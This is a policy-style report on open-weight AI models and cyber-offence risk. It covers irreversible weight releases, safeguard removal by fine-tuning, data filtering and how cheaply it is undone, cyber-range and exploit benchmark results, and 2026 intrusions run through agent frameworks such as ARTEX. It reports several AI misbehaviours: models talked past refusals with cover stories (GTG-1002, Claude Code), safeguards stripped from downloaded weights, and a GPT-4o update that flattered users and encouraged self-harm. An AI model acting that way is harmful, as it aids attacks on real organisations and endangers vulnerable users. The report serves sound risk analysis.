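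Puri also argues that a regulatory limit on computing low enough to block these campaigns would block a lot of ordinary work, because each of five typical business and research tasks uses more computing than any of the campaigns. This seems to be wrong for two of the tasks. He estimates that a day of email screening at a 1,000-person company takes at most 10¹⁵ operations, and a day of call-centre transcription at most 10¹⁴. By the same arithmetic as before, even the smallest version of the disinformation campaign takes about 10¹⁶. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds, because the disinformation campaign's range overlaps with that for protein research, so a limit on computing could not separate the two.

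The study therefore gives good reason to think that hardware limits won't prevent mass-produced deception. It provides little evidence about breaking into a defended network or designing a biological agent, tasks for which a small model may lack the skill.

### Why legitimate users want the weights

Running a model on local machines keeps its use private, which helps a law firm with confidential files as well as an attacker. It also lets a clinic with an unreliable internet connection keep using the model. Tse and colleagues add that users can adapt open-weight models to languages and specialist tasks that large companies neglect, and that security teams can run them on their own systems to find flaws and respond to attacks.

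Open weights also help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which a paid service doesn't give. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Users gain some independence too, since a supplier may raise its prices, change its terms or obey a government order to cut off a country, but it cannot take back a model that its customers already hold.

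Estimates of the economic value of open-weight models are less certain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of these models and relied partly on research into open-source software, which one study expects to add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Software and model weights differ in many ways, so this is only loose evidence for the value of open-weight models. The benefits are still real enough that many governments and companies would resist a ban on open releases, even if they took the risks seriously.

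### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that serves a closed model usually runs filters that check requests and answers. These filters are separate programs, so someone who runs the weights on their own machine can choose not to use them. Trained refusals, by contrast, are stored in the weights, but the holder can change those too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that late-stage training rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. A model that refuses to answer a question can therefore still contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

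Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless, widely used data can also erode refusals by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users lack the skill to do this, but that gives less protection than it might seem to, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered.

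Monitoring stops at release because requests no longer reach the developer. The company may know how often its model has been downloaded, but not what people do with it. A licence can forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how the model is used. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the licence.

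A developer can recall a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it or delete the old one.

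Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open releases than for closed ones, because developers have fewer ways to respond after an open release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If safeguards added late are weak, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with several models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on the same text after automatically removing documents about certain dual-use topics in biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. They measured the effect with relatively harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

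The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions but about as well on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could resist. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

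Filtering has limits that matter for containment. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool, although a person who can find the information that way may gain little from the model. None of the defences held when testers combined different kinds of attack. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, given a suitable dataset.

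Getting the data may be the main obstacle to retraining a model on dangerous knowledge that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless test questions and training texts they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. A filter might therefore stop someone with a gaming graphics card and no expertise, but it would be a weak barrier to a state laboratory with its own data.

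Maiwald and colleagues later tested filtering on protein models, a type of biological design tool, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on others largely unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But further training restored the lost performance, using only about $80 of computing even for the largest model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed one subject, medical text, while training a model. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much further training text as a filtered one to match an unfiltered model. That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to bigger models. Even if it did, further training that costs $100 for a filtered model would rise only to about $2,000.

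How well filtering works also depends on the subject and the developer's method. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science, and that one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. They regard it as an open question whether filtering works for cyber skills, because attacking and defending a system require closely overlapping knowledge. Removing everything useful to an intruder might also make the model a poor programming assistant.

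A developer could reduce that loss by training two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and keep the full model on its own servers. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but it would cost more, and it would work only if other developers did not publish an unfiltered model of similar ability.

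## What low-cost models can do in tests of offensive cyber skill

Tests published in July 2026 showed both the short lag that AISI measured and Kimi K3's wide gap behind the leading American models. These findings are compatible because closed models improved sharply in April.

### Two kinds of test

A narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

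According to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the best models solved under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025.

Someone who can solve separate tasks may still be unable to carry out an attack, which requires combining many steps and recovering when one fails. Researchers test for this ability in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Researchers record how many steps a model completes on average and how often it finishes the whole attack.

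The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The designers also built in a route to the goal. A model that finishes can therefore carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but it could succeed much less often against a competent security team.

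### The July 2026 study

AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks were at the easiest level, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model also attempted The Last Ones ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

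| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full range run | About $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| Cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

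The Opus and Sonnet models come from the American company Anthropic. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so its result doesn't depend on the easy tasks. AISI also repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models matched the same closed models. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

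The lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the cyber range, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when released. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind at long attacks, though only about five months behind on narrow tasks.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. An attacker might fix a planning problem with a better agent framework (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a planner), but a missing skill would be harder to supply.

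AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it had only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. An attacker with time to adjust the model and its tools could do better than the testers did. The results don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology.

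Other groups got similar figures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, although it placed the model's overall abilities two months further back. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the lag of open models at about 5.7 months, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. For models up to early 2026, a lag of about six months or slightly less is well supported.

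### What a successful attack costs

At $1.19, V4-Pro's range run looks far cheaper than one that costs $85. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an actual bill could differ. More importantly, the $1.19 covers an attempt, not necessarily a success, and V4-Pro's attempts did not get very far.

On average, a success costs the price of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a closed model costs $85 a run and finishes the range six times in ten, each success costs about $142. A model that costs $46 a run but finishes only once in ten costs $460 per success, so completing the attack with it is more expensive despite the lower price per run. But at $1.19 a run, a model would need to succeed only about once in 120 runs to match the $142.

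That makes very cheap models look attractive even if they usually fail, but the calculation assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of working. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail at the same step however many times it tries. Failure also does more harm to an attacker on a real network than on a cyber range, because a clumsy attempt may alert the owner and end the attacker's access.

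The comparison of $0.28 with $12.50 avoids this problem because both models solved those tasks every time. V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much. But the tasks were easy for both models, so the ratio doesn't show what V4-Pro would cost on a hard one.

A later test by A Security, an Israeli company, did measure cost per success. The company built web applications with planted flaws and used each model to run its own system for exploiting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. V4.1 Flash also found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model in the test. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, cost $10.49 per flaw, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. Open-weight models are therefore not always cheaper, and much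 of the saving in these tests comes from DeepSeek. The figures leave out several parts of the system, including the initial search for places to look, so a complete scan would cost more.

The testing company Vals AI got a similar result using simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks across two tests, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to the Russian technology site the-geek.ru (*DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). The cheaper model may be good enough for work that both kinds of model can do. This matters most to an attacker with a long list of ordinary targets, who can tolerate failing at many of them.

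Cheap tokens can also make up for some lack of ability. Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, ten million tokens per task instead of two million. The length of task it could solve half the time rose from about 3 hours of human expert work to more than 10. If open-weight models respond similarly, low prices let their users buy longer attempts as well as more of them.

### Kimi K3 and the newest closed models

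UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which is a set of tests from Carnegie Mellon University.

ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for partial progress across 16 measurable capabilities, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

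| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was furthest behind at the most serious kind of exploit, but it did finish The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The best closed models finished it six or seven times in ten.

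The table overstates the practical gap for an attacker who can use only the public version of a closed model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

The security company Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test, and closed models began to solve scenarios only in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in FrontierCyber, a harder set that involves finding flaws in real software.

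Irregular attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long periods of work, and less to basic security knowledge. That fits the results on The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 could finish but rarely did. It fits ExploitBench less well, because a model that fails to reach code execution on any of 41 flaws probably lacks some technical skill too.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may do better on general tests than on exploits because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. This explanation depends on the adviser's accusation, which is unproven.

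### Why a short lag can leave a wide gap

The lag is a length of time, while the gap in a test score is a difference in ability. Let F(t) be the ability of the best closed model at time t, and let L be the lag. The best open-weight model then has the ability F(t − L), and the gap between the two is:

gap = F(t) − F(t − L)

A model that lags the frontier by L months is therefore behind by however much the frontier improved in those months. A model four months behind is nearly as good as the closed models if they improved slowly in that time, but much weaker if they made a large jump.

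Such a jump happened in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. On ExploitBench it reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. According to Anthropic, no other model had done so on any of the flaws under the same conditions.

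In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Both April models did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a new trend.

GLM-5.2, released in June, had roughly the skills of a closed model from February, which put it four months behind and below the level reached in the April jump. AISI's study found a short lag because it identified the older closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, while the joint evaluation found a wide gap because it compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models.

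AISI warned that its lag figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. A developer that matched the February models with familiar methods might need new methods to match the April models. When Kimi K3 was released in July, more than three months after Mythos Preview, it did not match that model's exploit skills.

### Whether open-weight models have matched the April jump

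The best candidate so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model's cyber skills strong enough to require it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and restricted its own model, so it has some interest in showing that an open release is dangerous.

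Other testers also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

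Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on real, current software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which is much more than a benchmark task but well within the means of a criminal group.

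Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, which is based on GLM-5.3. Counting back from August, a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of January or February, before the jump. CAISI's estimate of four months puts it level with those of April, when the jump happened. Whether GLM-5.3 counts as having caught up therefore depends on the estimate.

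The evidence on whole attacks is also mixed. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 9 of 10 in a different test. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 has probably come close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits, but the evidence that it can sustain a long attack as well as Mythos Preview is much weaker.

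noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a developer does after the long and expensive first stage. If so, Z.ai went from a February level of skill to something near the April level in two months without training a new base model. Another group with GLM-5.2's weights might in principle have done the same if it had suitable data, engineers and a good deal of computing power. A government that watched only for new, very large training runs could miss such an improvement.

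### The frontier in December 2026

By the time GLM-5.3 approached the April models, closed models had moved further ahead. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately built route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it had posted the best result on The Last Ones in July.

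A typical successful run cost $429 and took about 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A skilled human team would cost far more. Most criminal groups could afford these prices, so an attacker's main obstacle is getting access to a model this capable without its safeguards.

Zero Energy is closer to a real company network than The Last Ones, but it still favours the attacker. Its machines had automated protection, but there was no security team to respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets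 but failed against fully hardened ones.

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone who downloads it can use it in roughly that condition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects this to happen in 2027, assuming open-weight models stay four to six months behind. GLM-5.3 gives that forecast some support because, in about that time, it closed much of the gap that opened in April. The forecast also depends on a company that can train such a model still choosing to publish it.

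## Who has used low-cost models in real intrusions

Attackers already use models far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2026, state-linked spies, criminals and at least one lone operator used low-cost models, most often DeepSeek's, in attacks on real organisations. The models clearly helped some of them work faster and attack more targets at once. There is much less evidence that a model let anyone carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before.

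Most of the evidence comes from companies that investigate break-ins and sell protection against them. They see more than anyone else, but they profit when customers take the threat seriously. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, follows its summary of one AI-run campaign with a list of the company's own AI defence services.

### How one attack tool spread

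Many of the 2026 attacks used ARTEX, an agent framework that a Chinese security engineer known as Autumn-27 published on GitHub. ARTEX automates penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's consent to find weak points. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that the project's page told users not to try it on real online systems.

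According to iTnews, ARTEX divides an intrusion among several agents and relies on outside AI models, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI, or any service with a compatible interface. A user can therefore switch to a cheaper or stronger model as soon as one is available, without changing the rest of the tool.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026, and Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the abuse. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a 13 November FBI alert warning that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were still circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and the search would have missed properly hidden panels, so the number is a poor guide to how many attackers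 use the tool.

Autumn-27 could not recall ARTEX, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. ARTEX is also easier to keep in circulation than a large model, because it is ordinary software and needs no special hardware. Even if every copy disappeared, attackers would have alternatives. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026), Google has seen them use similar frameworks called CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, and some have experimented with building their own.

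### State-linked groups

One of the largest documented campaigns came from Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China that the American security company CrowdStrike has followed since 2021. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that the group started using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single ARTEX controller. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

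CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that the attack had worked. The true number is probably higher than the nine confirmed.

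A human operator was in charge throughout, choosing the targets, setting the goals and stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In an attack on a Greek government body, the agents worked quickly but depended on login material from 2022 and 2024 that the operator already had. They used it to read email and reach the internal network.

CrowdStrike's attribution has some outside support. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese hacking group attacked the country's foreign ministry, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema's report *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same break-in.

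Microsoft traced a different ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group targeted hundreds of organisations from September 2026 and in several cases gained privileged access to their cloud systems in less than three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained a lasting foothold at "many organizations", as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports. It did not give a total or name the AI model, so the case is good evidence about ARTEX but does not show whether the group used a low-cost model.

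Storm-0940's widest attack went through ConnectWise, a company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. The group stole credentials for a ConnectWise backup service and tried to use them to enter more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. That figure is Microsoft's count of attempts, though the FBI later described it as access to all the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 of the accounts by 16 October. Nobody has published a full count of the accounts the group entered.

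It is also unclear how much of this required AI. The attackers went through the accounts in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggests an ordinary script. They guessed passwords more than 151,000 times at eight organisations, and every guess failed. The stolen credentials seem to have mattered more than the agents' speed, and nobody has explained how the group got them.

The Russian security company Kaspersky found a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and then installed CyberStrikeAI, which took over administrator accounts within three to four days. Kaspersky did not blame a known group, but the language of the scripts and the attackers' working hours suggested they spoke Chinese. Help Net Security's account does not identify the model.

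The evidence is weakest for the most prominent targets, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. In December 2026, American officials told The New York Times they suspected that hackers linked to China had used ARTEX to get into both agencies' systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert had not connected ARTEX to the breaches. China denies involvement.

State-linked groups had used AI this way before low-cost models were good enough. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that GTG-1002, which it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its closed model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic found that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* (2025). Outsiders have little way to check that figure because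 the records belong to Anthropic. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they were a security firm doing defensive tests. Four of the intrusions succeeded, according to the security company ZeroFox.

Anthropic could detect and stop GTG-1002 because Claude ran on its servers. It is uncertain whether anyone could have stopped Vapor Panda in the same way. If the group paid for DeepSeek through a hosting service, the host could have closed the account. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have run models on its own systems, where no provider would have seen the requests.

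### Individuals and criminal groups

A lone operator whom Unit 42 described in August 2026 had much less success than the state-linked groups. He used an agent framework called Hermes, mainly with DeepSeek, and sent it instructions over Telegram. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* reports that the agent then searched by itself for exposed systems, chose which products to attack, downloaded public attack code and tried to use it. None of these autonomous attacks succeeded.

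The operator also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, describes him as an opportunistic individual in China rather than part of a state programme. Unit 42 acknowledged that the campaign had "limited impacts" but still called the system a functional autonomous attack capability. That description is accurate in that the agent could carry out the sequence of steps without help, but the agent had not yet broken into anything.

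In September and October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX to discover flaws and break into particular services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI. The attacker's own work included writing instructions for the agents and trying to find a buyer for the data, with Claude's help requested for the search.

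By early October, at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media. The FBI said about 67,000 people had their data stolen. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, because the prompts were in Chinese and the ARTEX tool came from China. The tool's origin is weak evidence, since anyone could download it. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches were still unconfirmed.

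Organised criminals have adopted the same tools, although less is known about their results. iTnews reported that Google's investigators have encountered several groups using ARTEX since late August, including extortion crews. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told SiliconANGLE that a group he called Revenant Spider had used an AI agent in an intrusion, and that agents were now part of ransomware operations. Neither account gives the number of victims or names the model.

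Google described a more automated operation in November 2026. It had found an exposed server with a system that used several models, some running locally, to turn newly released security patches into attacks and launch them without a person involved. Google had not seen such a system before. Notes on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The server also held data from victims, but Help Net Security's account does not establish that the automated system stole it.

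### Why attackers chose DeepSeek

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 studied several hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state and found that they generally preferred DeepSeek to stronger models. Its researchers told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried in August 2026, that hackers liked DeepSeek's low cost and weak safeguards. The researchers had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

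That is some evidence that hardware still limits attackers, because K3 needs over a terabyte of memory. But Moonshot AI had published the model only in July, so hackers had little time to adopt it, and the researchers could not always tell which model an attacker had used. The FBI's November alert gives stronger evidence that attackers prefer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators analysed, which the FBI attributed to the models' capabilities, price and lack of visible safeguards.

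Price matters because agents use so much text. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the $2.50 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4, that would cost:

1,400 × $2.50 = $3,500

An espionage group could easily afford $3,500 for one target. For 200 targets of the same size, the bill would be $700,000, or $70,000 with a model at a tenth of the price. This example is rough, because most targets probably took less work and providers often discount repeated text, but a saving of that size still matters to an attacker with many targets. V4.1 Flash's result in A Security's test suggests that the cheaper model need not be much worse at the job.

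Some attackers steal access to AI services instead of paying for it. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google considers the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers. Its investigators found criminals breaking into cloud accounts to use the owners' AI services, in the worst cases running up charges of $1 million. Amazon found a group that used stolen access to run agents that searched for more access to steal. A stolen account is less dependable than a downloaded model because it lasts only until the owner or provider notices, but it can give an attacker with little money temporary use of an expensive model.

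Weak safeguards may matter less to attackers than their preference for DeepSeek suggests. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Talos, the security research team of the American company Cisco, found that most attackers could talk models into complying without sophisticated techniques. TeamT5 also described a group that posed as an engineer to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help it move through a Taiwanese company's systems. Safeguards make an attacker's work slower and riskier, which may lead some attackers to use another model, but they have not reliably stopped determined groups.

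### What the AI added

The attacks worked much like earlier ones. People contributed something important in every case where investigators have described the human role in detail.

| Case | What people contributed | What the AI did | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | Targets, goals, old login material, key decisions | Worked through many networks at once | Activity inside 9 organisations |
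| GTG-1002 | A cover story for the model, some supervision | 80 to 90% of the operation, by Anthropic's estimate | 4 intrusions |
| Kaspersky's case | The initial break-in | Explored the network and took it over | Control of administrator accounts |
| South Korean firms | Written instructions, attempts to sell the data | Found flaws and helped break into services | Theft of customer data |
| Unit 42's lone operator | Instructions, separate attacks by hand | Chose targets and attempted attacks | None by AI, 3 by hand |

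Speed is the best-documented gain. Meyers told CyberScoop that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, or nearly 40 times as many. But iTnews reports that ARTEX generates hundreds of log entries through trial and error, so many of the extra commands are probably failed attempts that a skilled person would not have made. The time a whole job takes is a better measure. Google described a suspected criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

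The gain in scale also looks real, though nobody has measured it well. CrowdStrike, quoted in The National Law Review (2026), thinks ARTEX let one operator use more techniques against more targets at once than would be possible by hand. Vapor Panda also moved into industries it had not been known to target. TeamT5 reported that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine tasks to AI, but new orders or extra staff could also have raised the number. The count also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

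Evidence that models give attackers new skills is harder to find. The best example is from May 2026, when Google disrupted a criminal group that was preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in an online administration tool. Gorge News Center's *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) reports that Google found evidence the group had used a language model to discover the flaw. Finding such flaws usually takes a specialist. But the case is weak evidence about low-cost models or beginners, because Google did not name the model and called the group prominent.

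To observe uplift in a beginner, investigators would need to find someone who had failed at an attack and then succeeded with a model's help. No public case fits that description well. The South Korean attacker comes closest, since one person may have stolen data from several banks in a few weeks, but nobody outside the investigation knows how skilled that person already was.

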